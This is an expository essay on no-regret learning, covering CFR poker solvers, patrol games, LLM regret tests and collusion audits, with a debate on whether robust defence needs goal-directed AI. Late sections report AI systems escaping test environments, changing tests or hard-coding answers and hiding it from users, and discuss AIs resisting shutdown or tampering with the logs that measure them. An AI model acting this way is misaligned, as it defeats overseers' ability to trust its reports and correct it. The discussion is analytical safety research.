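Two-player poker suits no-regret learning well. It is zero-sum, so the guarantee that protects the guard applies, and every hand starts over with the same stakes, so no mistake is permanent. The hidden cards and the size of the game make it difficult, because a complete plan must specify what to do with every holding after every sequence of bets. There are too many plans for Hedge to treat each one as an action. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards, has only 288 decision points but more than $10^{86}$ plans (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*).

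### One small learner per decision point

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoid the list of plans by placing a small no-regret learner at every decision point. A decision point covers all the situations a player can't tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's cards. The method is called *counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR. Two copies of the program play each other repeatedly, and in each iteration $t$ the program does the following for every decision point $I$ and action $a$:

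1. Calculate $u_t(I,a)$, the player's average earnings from $I$ if it takes action $a$ there and otherwise keeps to its current probabilities.
2. Subtract $u_t(I)$, its average earnings from $I$ under those probabilities.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would allow the game to reach $I$ if the player were trying to get there.
4. Add the result to the action's running total of regret.
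5. For the next iteration, give each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total. If no action has one, make all of them equally likely.

Suppose the cards and the opponent's play allow the player to reach a decision point with probability 0.2, where calling would earn 1 and the player's current mix of actions earns 0.4. The regret for calling then rises by $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. If the total regrets are now −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, the player will next call with probability 3/4 and raise with probability 1/4. This rule, called *regret matching*, comes from Blackwell's work on repeated games.

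The probability in step 3 leaves out the player's own choices, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". A player who currently never raises still learns how to play after a raise and may discover that raising is a good idea.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the player's regret against the best complete plan is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its decision points. Each learner can therefore work separately. If the player has $N$ decision points with at most $A$ actions each, and payoffs span a range of $\Delta$, average regret after $T$ iterations is at most

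$$\frac{\Delta N\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Both copies have low regret, so their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

They applied CFR to heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and just under $10^{18}$ states. By grouping similar hands, they reduced it to an *abstract game* with about 1.65 trillion states and 57 million decision points. They measured the strategy's *exploitability*, the amount beyond the value of the game that it loses on average to the worst possible opponent. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

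With these numbers, the general bound is more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, far looser than the measured result. Zinkevich and colleagues mention a tighter bound for poker that doesn't depend on how finely the cards are grouped, but the measurement is better evidence than either bound. But the measurement applies only inside the abstract game. An opponent who distinguishes between hands that the program treats as identical might win much more.

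### Cepheus and the limits of match results

Bowling and colleagues solved the limit game without grouping any hands. Their program, Cepheus, has a strategy for all $3.19\times10^{14}$ decision points. They used CFR+, a variant that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be played again as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

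Cepheus plays the final strategy from this computation, even though the usual theory covers only the average over all iterations. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average but discarded it after finding it more exploitable.

The exploitability of Cepheus in the full game is 0.986 mbb a hand. One mbb is a thousandth of the *big blind*, a forced bet at the start of each hand. To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays perfectly against Cepheus for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. Over those 61 million hands he would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically move the total by about 39,000, so he would still have roughly a 6% chance of losing overall.

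Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponents, and visitors to its website could inspect its strategy while playing against it. Only its cards and random draws were hidden. Over two years and about 3.6 million hands, it won 169.9 mbb a hand from them, with a 95% margin of 5.2. Many of these visitors were weak or soon gave up, so Bowling and colleagues also looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players on half of their hands and measured Cepheus's winnings on the other half, to avoid mistaking lucky players for strong ones. Cepheus still won 87 mbb a hand from the top fifth.

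They also compared earlier programs' exploitability with their results in long matches against Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to its worst-case opponent (mbb a hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in pieces, which allowed finer detail but removed the guarantee. Matches against Cepheus didn't reveal the weakness, even though Cepheus plays essentially perfectly, because it doesn't adjust its play to exploit opponents. Ordinary matches are also noisy. Even over 100,000 hands, the 95% margin of error is about 31 mbb, which is more than any of these programs lost to Cepheus.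 In games too large for anyone to calculate exploitability, a winning record is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than the exploitability figure calculated for Cepheus.

### Libratus: what it learned before the match and during it

Two-player no-limit poker has about $10^{161}$ decision points because players can bet any amount up to everything they have. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that combines three kinds of computation.

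Before the match, Libratus played against itself in a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes and grouped hands. It used a version of CFR that samples parts of the game to compute a *blueprint* strategy for the whole simplified game.

Libratus followed the blueprint in the early betting rounds of each hand. From the third of the four rounds, or earlier if little of the game remained, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand in real time. Solving the rest of the hand in isolation can be dangerous, because the opponent may have reached this point with different cards than the program assumes. Libratus therefore solved a modified game in which the opponent, for each hand he might hold, could either play on or take the amount the blueprint expected that hand to earn. This pushes the new strategy to do about as well as the blueprint against every possible hand. In one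 small test game, solving the endgame without this protection raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb a hand, while adding the protection lowered it to about 10.

Each night, Libratus repaired gaps in its strategy that its opponents had found. When an opponent made an unfamiliar bet in an early round, the program treated it as the nearest size in the blueprint. It is safe to treat a bet of \$101 as \$100, but a bet of \$150 may need a different response. Overnight, Libratus selected several first-round bet sizes, favouring those that the humans had used often and that were far from any size already in its strategy. It computed responses to them and added those that were finished by morning.

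Libratus played four professionals who specialized in this form of poker over 20 days in January 2017. It won by 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of the four individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which corresponds to a standard error of about 40 mbb a hand. The calculation treats the hands as independent and identically distributed, which is only approximately right because both sides changed their play during the match.

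The three computations differ in how much they respond to the human players. Self-play used no data about them. The real-time solver responded to their bets in the current hand. Only the overnight repairs carried information from one day to the next, and they mostly used the humans' bets to decide where more computation was worthwhile. Libratus then looked for a response that would be hard to exploit, so the repairs were useful against any opponent. A riskier form of repair assumed that opponents would use a particular bet size, but Libratus used the resulting strategy only against someone who chose that size most of the time.

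Brown and Sandholm avoided modeling the opponents' habits because a program that changes its play to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable itself. Hedge limits that risk for the guard, who chooses among ten actions over thousands of nights. The same approach doesn't work well in poker because the game has too many decision points and a match has too few hands.

The match is therefore strong evidence that regret minimization can compute a strategy that experts can't beat over 20 days. It is weaker evidence about learning from a live opponent, because nobody played a second match with the repairs switched off.

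### Six players and no equilibrium guarantee

With more than two players, CFR still keeps each player's regret growing more slowly than the number of iterations, but the average strategies are no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Even an equilibrium strategy might not help a player. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of players who each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player independently chooses an arrangement and picks a point from it, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

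Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, uses the same general approach as Libratus without the overnight repairs. It computed its blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server, which would cost about \$144 at cloud prices. During play it searches for better strategies, but it doesn't adjust to its opponents' tendencies.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won 48 mbb a hand with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb a hand with a standard error of 15. These figures include a statistical correction that removes much of the luck.

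Brown and Sandholm's p-values of 0.028 and 0.014 come from one-sided tests of whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb a hand, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain. One of the two professionals in the second experiment, Chris Ferguson, lost 25 mbb a hand with a standard error of 20, so his loss could easily be bad luck.

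The professionals in the first experiment had 12 days to look for a weakness in a fixed strategy and didn't find one large enough to win. In other games, people took longer to find weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them as they gained experience. They suggest this may be because the methods behind those programs didn't guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. Researchers have also trained adversaries that reliably beat a fixed version of KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

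### Patrols and other security problems

Security forces already use game theory to decide where to send guards. Bowling and colleagues mention systems for airport checkpoints, air marshal schedules and coast guard patrols. These systems calculate a randomized schedule from estimates of what each target is worth and what attackers want, and they don't learn by regret minimization during operation. They resemble the guard with the ten-sided die, except that doors of unequal value get unequal probabilities. Their use shows that organizations can put randomized strategies into practice, but it doesn't test a no-regret learner in the field.

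Online learning could help when the defender doesn't know what attackers want. In 2015, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues gave no-regret algorithms for a repeated patrol game in which the defender chooses a randomized patrol each round and an attacker makes his best response to it. The attacker's type can change from round to round in any order, as long as it comes from a known list. The baseline is the best fixed randomized patrol, judged by how each attacker would have responded to it. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary regret, which ignores how opponents would have responded to a different strategy, but it assumes that attackers respond perfectly and don't plan ahead.

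The result is a theorem about mathematical attackers rather than human ones. It doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately hits an unattractive target for a month to mislead the defender. Poker professionals were free to probe and mislead Libratus, so the poker matches are a better test against human ingenuity. But the designers of a patrol have to guess its rules and payoffs, which are known exactly in poker.

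### Do language models have low regret?

General-purpose language models may behave as if they were designed to minimize regret, although they aren't. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* with GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. In each round, they gave the model the past losses of every action and asked it to assign each action a probability for the next round. They told it to use the history but not how, and didn't mention regret.

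A finite experiment can't prove that average regret tends to zero, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds. The second fits a curve of the form $R_t \approx c\,t^{\beta}$ to total regret and checks whether $\beta$ is below 1. In the longest runs, which had 500 rounds and two actions, GPT-4o saw only the running total of each action's losses. They compared GPT-4o with two standard no-regret algorithms, follow the regularized leader and follow the perturbed leader. The table shows the fitted values of $\beta$.

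| How the losses arise | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Regular cycle | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

If a game becomes ten times longer, regret grows about sevenfold at $\beta=0.85$ and fourfold at $\beta=0.6$, so GPT-4o appears to be learning, but more slowly than the algorithms. In shorter runs with the full history, GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than the algorithms.

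Both tests are lenient. A learner whose total regret is $t+1$ after $t$ rounds passes both, even though its average regret never drops below 1. It passes the first because its average regret, $1+1/t$, falls every round, and it passes the second with a $\beta$ slightly below 1. Random losses and smooth trends are also easier to handle than the losses an opponent could devise.

Park and colleagues also tested the models in repeated games, using six standard games, run 20 times each, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models passed the regret tests in most cases, and their regret was often lower than that of the standard algorithms. Low regret doesn't always mean that the models played well. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the six standard games, a player must defect nearly always to have low regret.

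To make the test harder, Park and colleagues tried sequences that defeat a learner who always follows the current leader. GPT-4 handled a strictly alternating sequence easily, because it noticed the pattern and predicted the next loss. It had more trouble with two other sequences:

- **Noisy alternation.** The better action still alternated, but the losses varied from round to round.
- **An adaptive opponent.** After the model stated its probabilities, the opponent gave a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other.

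On both, over 20 runs each, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo passed the tests for low regret.

The adaptive opponent works like the attacker who always goes to the least-watched door, but with two doors instead of ten. Each round, it assigns a loss of 10 to the action the learner is more likely to choose and 0 to the other. The two losses always add up to 10, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average. A learner that puts probability 0.9 on one action each round has an expected loss of 9, so its regret averages at least 4 a round. Hedge avoids this by keeping its probabilities nearly even, but a model that puts too much probability on its latest guess does not.

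Park and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about why the models often succeed. If the training text records choices by people who picked the action with the lowest total loss, with some random error, a model that predicts those choices will behave like follow the perturbed leader. The models' own explanations fit this, since they often mention adding up past losses and randomizing. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows enough about the training data to check the assumptions. If the hypothesis is right, a seller who offers free goods first and overpriced ones later could exploit such a model while its regret stayed low, because follow the perturbed leader is mean-based.

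A more direct way to get low regret is to train a model for it. Park and colleagues introduced a *regret-loss*, which scores a model by the regret of its decisions over sample sequences of losses and needs no examples of correct choices. They show that minimizing this loss in a very simple Transformer with a single attention layer can automatically produce the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. They also trained separate Transformers with this loss, and in their experiments these had low regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 had failed.

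Much more capable models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these failures are a starting point for testing rather than a limit on what language models can do. A model that can run code could also execute Hedge instead of choosing probabilities itself, but that ability doesn't guarantee that it would use Hedge without being prompted or keep following it under pressure.

### Auditing regret from logs

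Park and colleagues could calculate regret exactly because they set every loss and the models output their probabilities. In a deployed system, an auditor has only the log. Under full information, a log of the attacked and watched doors is enough to calculate the guard's regret. Under bandit feedback, the auditor has to estimate the losses the guard would have had at the other doors. This requires each night's choice, its result and the probability with which the guard chose that door.

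Suppose the attacker tried door 4 on 1,000 of 10,000 nights. If the guard watched it with probability 0.1 every night, the log will contain about 100 meetings there. The auditor counts each as ten attacks, as Exp3 would, and the estimated total will typically be off by about 95. If the guard watched door 4 with probability 0.01, the log will contain only about ten meetings, each counted as 100 attacks, and the typical error rises to about 315. If he never watched it, the log contains no direct evidence about door 4. If the log records his choices but not his probabilities, the auditor doesn't know how much weight to give each meeting.

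Competing sellers' pricing algorithms might settle on high prices without any agreement between the firms, which is a practical problem for regulators. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of the data that a seller's own algorithm collects. These data include what the seller sold at the prices it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. A good pricing algorithm can still collect enough data to pass the test, while one that has colluded on high prices cannot.

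Regret ignores how opponents would respond to a different move, which makes it misleading in the prisoner's dilemma but useful to a regulator. Each member of a cartel could earn more by undercutting the others at their current prices, and holds back only because they would retaliate. The profit it gives up counts as regret, so a no-regret learner can't keep to a price-fixing agreement.

External regret is too weak a standard for the audit because opponents can manipulate a learner that satisfies it. The audit instead uses *calibrated regret*, which, like swap regret, measures how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it charged with another. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which this stronger requirement is needed to rule out algorithms that promote collusion, even if sellers have no private information about the market.

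The first version of the audit required algorithms to give every price some chance in every round, which loses money because some prices are obviously bad. The refined version drops this requirement by assuming the worst about whatever the data don't show. A seller can avoid absurd prices and still pass, but the log must record the probabilities of the prices the seller might have charged. It is still an open problem how to remove the need for that record, at least for algorithms that learn slowly, and how to reduce the amount of data the audit needs.

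The audit can also miss high prices if the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. Suppose a seller who charges $p$ sells $10-p$ units, and each unit costs it 2. Its profit is $(p-2)(10-p)$, which is highest at a price of 6, where it earns 16. If it always charges 8, it earns 12 and has a regret of 4 a round. But if each unit had cost 6, a price of 8 would have maximized its profit and the regret would be zero. A regulator who can't rule out a cost of 6 therefore can't conclude that this seller fails the audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found the same problem in experiments, and suggests that regulators may need to examine the circumstances of the case as well as the test result.

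The audit also needs a log that nobody has altered, since tampering can keep the calculated regret low.

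## Whether robust play requires open-ended goal pursuit

The poker programs could rely on the rules to limit what their opponents did. Opponents could bluff, probe and bet unusual amounts, but they couldn't play a card that wasn't in the deck. Attackers outside games can often act outside the expected set of moves, which is the main reason to think that a defender must be able to look for new methods of its own.

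### The case for open-ended pursuit

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares bases his argument on long tasks rather than hostile opponents. AI systems at the time were poor at large engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact. He reasons that the world is large, mostly unobserved and full of surprises, so a plan made at the start will fail somewhere. To reach a distant target anyway, a system must notice the failure, find a way round it and turn back towards the same target.

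A system "wants" an outcome, in what Soares calls the behaviorist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. It doesn't need to have feelings. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in might.

This matters for safety because Soares thinks that training is very unlikely to produce exactly the target the programmers intended, much as evolution selected people for having descendants and people then invented birth control. A system that is good at getting round obstacles may also treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Although his post isn't about adversaries, his reasoning about obstacles applies well to them, since they create obstacles on purpose and prefer ones that nobody foresaw.

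Gwern reaches a similar view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by considering competition. He compares systems that only answer questions with systems that act. If human approval takes half the time needed for a decision, no improvement in the software can make decisions more than twice as fast. A system that acts can also choose its own experiments, so it learns about situations that rarely appear in records of human experts. Gwern expects competitors to find the gaps in a system trained only on such records.

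In *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that longer tasks require more initiative and that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Developers are also deliberately building agents, because customers and investors want them.

Applied to adversaries, the argument runs like this:

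1. An opponent can exploit any system that has a fixed task and a method he can find out.
2. To avoid this, the system must find new means when its old ones fail.
3. A system that reliably finds new means is pursuing an outcome open-endedly.

### Whether getting round obstacles is the same as wanting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the last of these steps in a reply to Soares. A system that is good at working out which action would maximize X may be just as good at working out which would maximize Y. Agents built from language models already find ways around obstacles when asked, and a different prompt gives them a different target. Arguments about AI risk need the stronger claim that people can't control what the system wants or test for it. Christiano thought that Soares's definition didn't clearly separate this claim from the ability to pursue a given goal. He agreed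 that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he linked this to earning high reward in many contexts rather than to long tasks.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a complete plan for a complicated project because there are too many contingencies. A useful plan therefore has to include a reasoner that keeps running as events unfold, and people need to make that reasoner safe. Critics replied that they could ask the system for its next step after each event. One of them imagined a six-month project in which a human rates each hour of the system's work by how promising it looks. The system would then learn to take steps that a rater approves of, which needn't involve caring how the project ends. The discussion didn't settle how much worse such a system would perform.

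The disagreement is partly about how much we can infer from humans. Soares points out that humans keep looking for a good meal even after hunting their prey to extinction, and thinks evolution gave us lasting wants because they work. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, replies in effect that every intelligence we have known is a product of evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence in general. Evolution had to produce creatures that could keep themselves alive for years, which a guard's algorithm doesn't have to do. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, says that writers on AI risk often assume goal-directedness without stating it, which makes the assumption hard to question.

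### The step that no-regret learning refutes

No-regret learning challenges a different step in the argument, from "fixed and known" to "exploitable". That step fails in repeated zero-sum games with a complete list of actions, where an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing Hedge's code. It also fails in general-sum games for learners with low swap regret, which are just as bounded. This objection is an inference from the theorems, not an argument Christiano made against Soares.

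In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano applies no-regret guarantees to the control of AI systems. The guarantees are relative to a class of alternatives. He notes that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, regret must in general grow in proportion to time, because a learner can't always judge one strategy from data it collected while following another. A guard with full information can make that judgment, but no-regret learning doesn't help with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where the learner can't.

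Some of Gwern's evidence for agents is also evidence for bounded adaptation. One example is the multi-armed bandit, where an adaptive method has much lower regret than any fixed plan. Exp3 adapts and gathers its own data while choosing only among ten doors. Another is AlphaGo, the Go program that became superhuman by playing against itself. It found moves that no human had recorded, but it could only play Go.

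Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool and sometimes beat it, since the agent can always choose not to act. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon for its experiments to be worthwhile. These conditions matter a great deal. Going from ten actions to 1,000 raises Exp3's regret bound over 10,000 nights from about 679 to about 11,750. That is more than the number of nights, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. If some of the extra actions are traps, experimenting with them may be worse than not having them.

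### Single contests and wrongly specified losses

A regret bound is useless for a single night, because Hedge's bound for one round is 1.07 and nobody can lose more than 1. The guard needs about 460 nights before the bound guarantees that he is within 0.05 a night of the value of the game, and about 11,500 for 0.01.

If the designers know what every door is worth, they can calculate the best randomized strategy beforehand, and it works from the first night. If they don't, no learner can make up for that in a contest that lasts one move. A goal-pursuing system might do better by investigating the attacker in advance, but so might the designers or a separate intelligence service. Preparation therefore matters in a single contest, but this doesn't settle who should do it.

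A wrong loss is a more serious problem because more practice doesn't help. Suppose door 10 leads to the vault and a break-in there costs 100 times as much as anywhere else, but the designers assigned every break-in a loss of 1. The attacker tries door 1 on 60% of nights and door 10 on the rest. Hedge soon keeps the guard at door 1 almost all the time, because that door has the most attacks. Over 10,000 nights, the attacker gets into the vault nearly 4,000 times, at a true cost of almost 400,000. A guard who stayed at door 10 would have allowed about 6,000 break-ins at door 1, at a true cost of about 6,000.

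The guard's expected regret on the recorded losses is still at most 107. If the designers had entered the right costs, Hedge would have kept his expected true cost to at most about 16,700.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that mistakes of this general kind are inevitable, because developers can't in practice express everything they intend in a formal objective. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it. The paper also argues that nobody can tell in advance how far an objective can be optimized before it fails, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

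None of this favours open-ended pursuit. The worst a guard with the wrong loss function can do is stand at the wrong door, whereas a system that pursued the same mistaken objective with new means could do damage in many more ways. Soares himself expects goal-pursuing systems to end up with unintended targets. A system that understood what the owner cares about might notice the mistake about the vault, but it could report it without being free to act on it.

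### The eleventh door

Now suppose the attacker uses a hidden eleventh door that isn't on the list every night. The guard loses 1 each night whichever door he watches, so after 10,000 nights he has lost 10,000. Watching any one door on the list every night would have lost the same amount, so his regret is zero. Hedge learns nothing from these losses, because each morning it multiplies all ten weights by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

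The theorem about zero-sum games also remains true. The attacker now has a move that beats every move the guard has, so the value of the game is 1, and the guard's average loss is no higher than 1.

The better a defence works against the attacks on its list, the more an attacker gains by using one that isn't on it. A competent attacker was already beating the single guard about nine nights in ten, so the eleventh door gains him only about 1,000 more break-ins. If the owner had hired ten guards and posted one at each listed door, the eleventh door would raise the total from 0 to 10,000.

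Under full information, one of the ten doors should show a loss of 0 after every attack, so a single morning with ten losses of 1 proves that the attacker came in some other way. Detecting this takes longer under bandit feedback. A guard who picks doors at random with equal probability has a one in ten chance each night of meeting an attacker who uses a listed door, so 44 nights in a row without a meeting would have a probability of less than 1% if the attacker were using one. A small program could check for this and alert the designers, and it would be no more open-ended than Hedge. But Hedge doesn't make this check, and an auditor who looked only at regret would see a perfect record.

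Once somebody has found the door, adding it to the list as the eleventh raises Hedge's regret bound over 10,000 nights only from 107 to 109. Designers still can't solve the problem in advance by making the list very long, because every entry has to name something the guard can do.

They can, however, prepare for surprises without knowing what the surprises will be. Suppose the owner with ten guards can also seal the building for a night, which stops attacks by any route but costs her half as much as a break-in. If she uses Hedge to choose between opening and sealing the building, her regret bound over 10,000 nights is about 59. She expects to lose at most 59 if the attacker never finds another way in. If he uses the hidden door every night, she expects to lose at most 5,059 instead of 10,000, even if nobody discovers the door. The weak point is the assumption that sealing works against routes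 nobody has thought of.

### Who adds the door

To find the door himself, the guard would need to pursue an open-ended goal. He would have to care about keeping people out rather than about ten numbers, and search among means that nobody had given him. According to a later review of Soares's post, "finds out-of-the-box solutions" and "sometimes games its reward" can describe the same ability. A guard who can find a door behind a bookcase may also find and alter the log from which the designers calculate his losses.

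The designers could look for the door instead. The guard then stays bounded, but the guard and the designers together do what Soares describes, since they keep returning to the same target despite unforeseen obstacles. His claim may well be true of the whole organization, with people supplying the open-endedness.

Drexler would give much of this work to AI systems while keeping each one bounded. He separates providing a service from developing the system that provides it. Both tasks have to finish without undue cost or delay, as do asking users what they want, configuring systems, monitoring their quality and upgrading them. In his sketch of automated engineering design, no component has the task of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world. In the building example, one program might flag unexplained break-ins, another might search the floor plans for unlisted entrances, and a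 third might update the guard's list once the owner agrees. Libratus's overnight repairs followed a similar pattern, although the rules of poker had already defined every possible bet.

Drexler cares about bounds because of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival and more resources. Even a system with a narrow goal can do this. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that turns everything it can reach into chess computers to play the best possible game of chess. Drexler replies that the argument applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond the text it is translating. Any effort it put into its own survival would be wasted, and developers could train it away.

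Security is a harder case than translation because the work of keeping a building safe never ends. Dividing the work into nights solves this for the guard, whose choice depends only on past losses. This solution is less convincing for the program that searches for unlisted entrances, because that search has no natural end and the program can do it well only if it can reason as an attacker would. A budget and a deadline would have to limit the search.

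Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also argues that a simple objective can become dangerous when the available actions are too broad. For example, a learning system with full access to the internet, told to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts, could bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid.

His design therefore moves the open-endedness and divides it among separate parts, but doesn't remove it. This is still worth doing because people can test, stop or replace each part separately, and no single part has to pursue one outcome for years.

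### Whether the new door arrives in time

The divided design has to close new routes quickly enough to keep up with the attacker. Suppose that all ten listed doors have guards, that the attacker finds a new route every 90 nights, and that the designers need 30 nights to discover and close it. He then gets in on a third of nights. If an automated service closes each new route after one night, he gets in on one night in 90. If the designers need 90 nights, he always has a way in. The guards' learning algorithm does not affect these figures.

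Drexler addresses the problem of speed by splitting decisions by type. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, where a slow response loses, AI systems will act directly. In choosing a strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also present people with excellent options. People can also approve fast responses ahead of time. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan but includes a massive response at short notice. The building's owner could decide once that the building seals itself after any unexplained break-in and that new doors go on the list without her approval.

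Gwern thinks that competition tends to erode human control. He describes military drone operators becoming rubber stamps, and drivers who follow their navigation system and lose the ability to check it. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters began by choosing most of the moves and using the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were deciding more and more games, and people now mostly prepare the program's openings. Gwern presents this as a case of humans becoming useless, but preparing openings is slow strategic work done before the game, which is where Drexler expects people to remain.

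The hidden door has features of both the strategic and tactical sides of Drexler's division. Changing what a defender is able to do looks like a strategic decision, but an attacker who finds new routes within minutes would force the defender to make it at tactical speed. Drexler expects surprises that require very fast, large-scale changes of strategy to be rare, especially if decision makers have had superhuman advice beforehand. He also argues that defenders could have far greater resources than any attacker for gathering intelligence, planning and responding. These 2019 forecasts depend on defenders having strong AI services before attackers have strong agents. Greater resources also help the defender less when the attacker needs only one route and the defender has to find them all.

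Some evidence suggests that AI systems take actions outside the given list when they can. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. They also quote Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Some users said it hid this cheating from them. These cases show that current training methods can produce systems that use means nobody intended. That is a reason to expect the same of AI attackers, but it doesn't show that a defender has to be built that way. None of the cases involved an attack on a learning defender. They also all date from before mid-2025, so we can't infer from them how often today's much more capable models behave like this.

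### Whether the guard is already an agent

Hedge arguably wants something by Soares's definition. It keeps expected regret below 107 over 10,000 nights for every possible sequence of losses, so it produces the same outcome despite any obstacle a ten-door game can contain. Soares says that even a chess program shows a certain type of wanting because it wins however its opponent moves, though chess programs lack a proof like Hedge's.

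But Hedge achieves low regret, which doesn't make the building safe. While the attacker uses the hidden door, the guard keeps watching the other ten with equal probability, because Hedge only chooses among the options it is given.

Hedge poses a problem for the claim that robustness requires wanting. If Hedge counts as wanting something, the claim may be true, but the worrying consequences don't follow, because Hedge can't resist a shutdown and has no use for more resources. If wanting requires looking beyond a given list of actions, then Hedge shows that a system can be robust in a repeated zero-sum game without wanting anything. Hedge also illustrates Christiano's point about prompts. If someone reverses the losses and resets the weights, the guard learns to avoid the attacker, and nothing in the algorithm resists the change.

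Soares can reply that wanting comes in degrees, as his post says repeatedly. Hedge would then rank low because its obstacles are all of one kind. That seems fair, but it makes the claim much weaker. A defender would need only as much wanting as the variety of obstacles it faces requires, which in some contests is very little.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also relies on talking about AI as though it had desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI in those terms at all.

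### Foresight within a task

Opponents who plan ahead might seem to require defenders who plan ahead. The standard guarantees need surprisingly little foresight:

| Guarantee | What the learner uses | What designers must know about the opponent | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low external regret | Past losses of each action | Nothing | None |
| Low swap regret | The same losses, weighted separately for each action it might replace | Nothing | None |
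| Low policy regret, by playing in blocks | Average loss over each block | An upper limit on his memory | None, but it must wait for his reaction |

A learner with low swap regret does not plan ahead, yet it limits even an opponent who has planned the whole game to about that opponent's Stackelberg value. Against an opponent with unbounded memory, even planning ahead cannot guarantee low policy regret in general.

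Planning becomes useful when the learner's position limits its next move. Suppose a guard needs two nights to walk between the front door and the back door, and protects neither while walking. In every ten nights, the attacker tries the front on the first nine and the back on the tenth, when the payroll is there. The guard loses 1 for each successful break-in at the front and 10 for one at the back. If he always stays at the front, he loses 10 every ten nights, and if he always stays at the back, he loses 9. If he knows the pattern, he can leave the front after the seventh night, reach the back in time for the tenth, and then return. He then loses 4 every ten nights, 1 for each night he spends walking.

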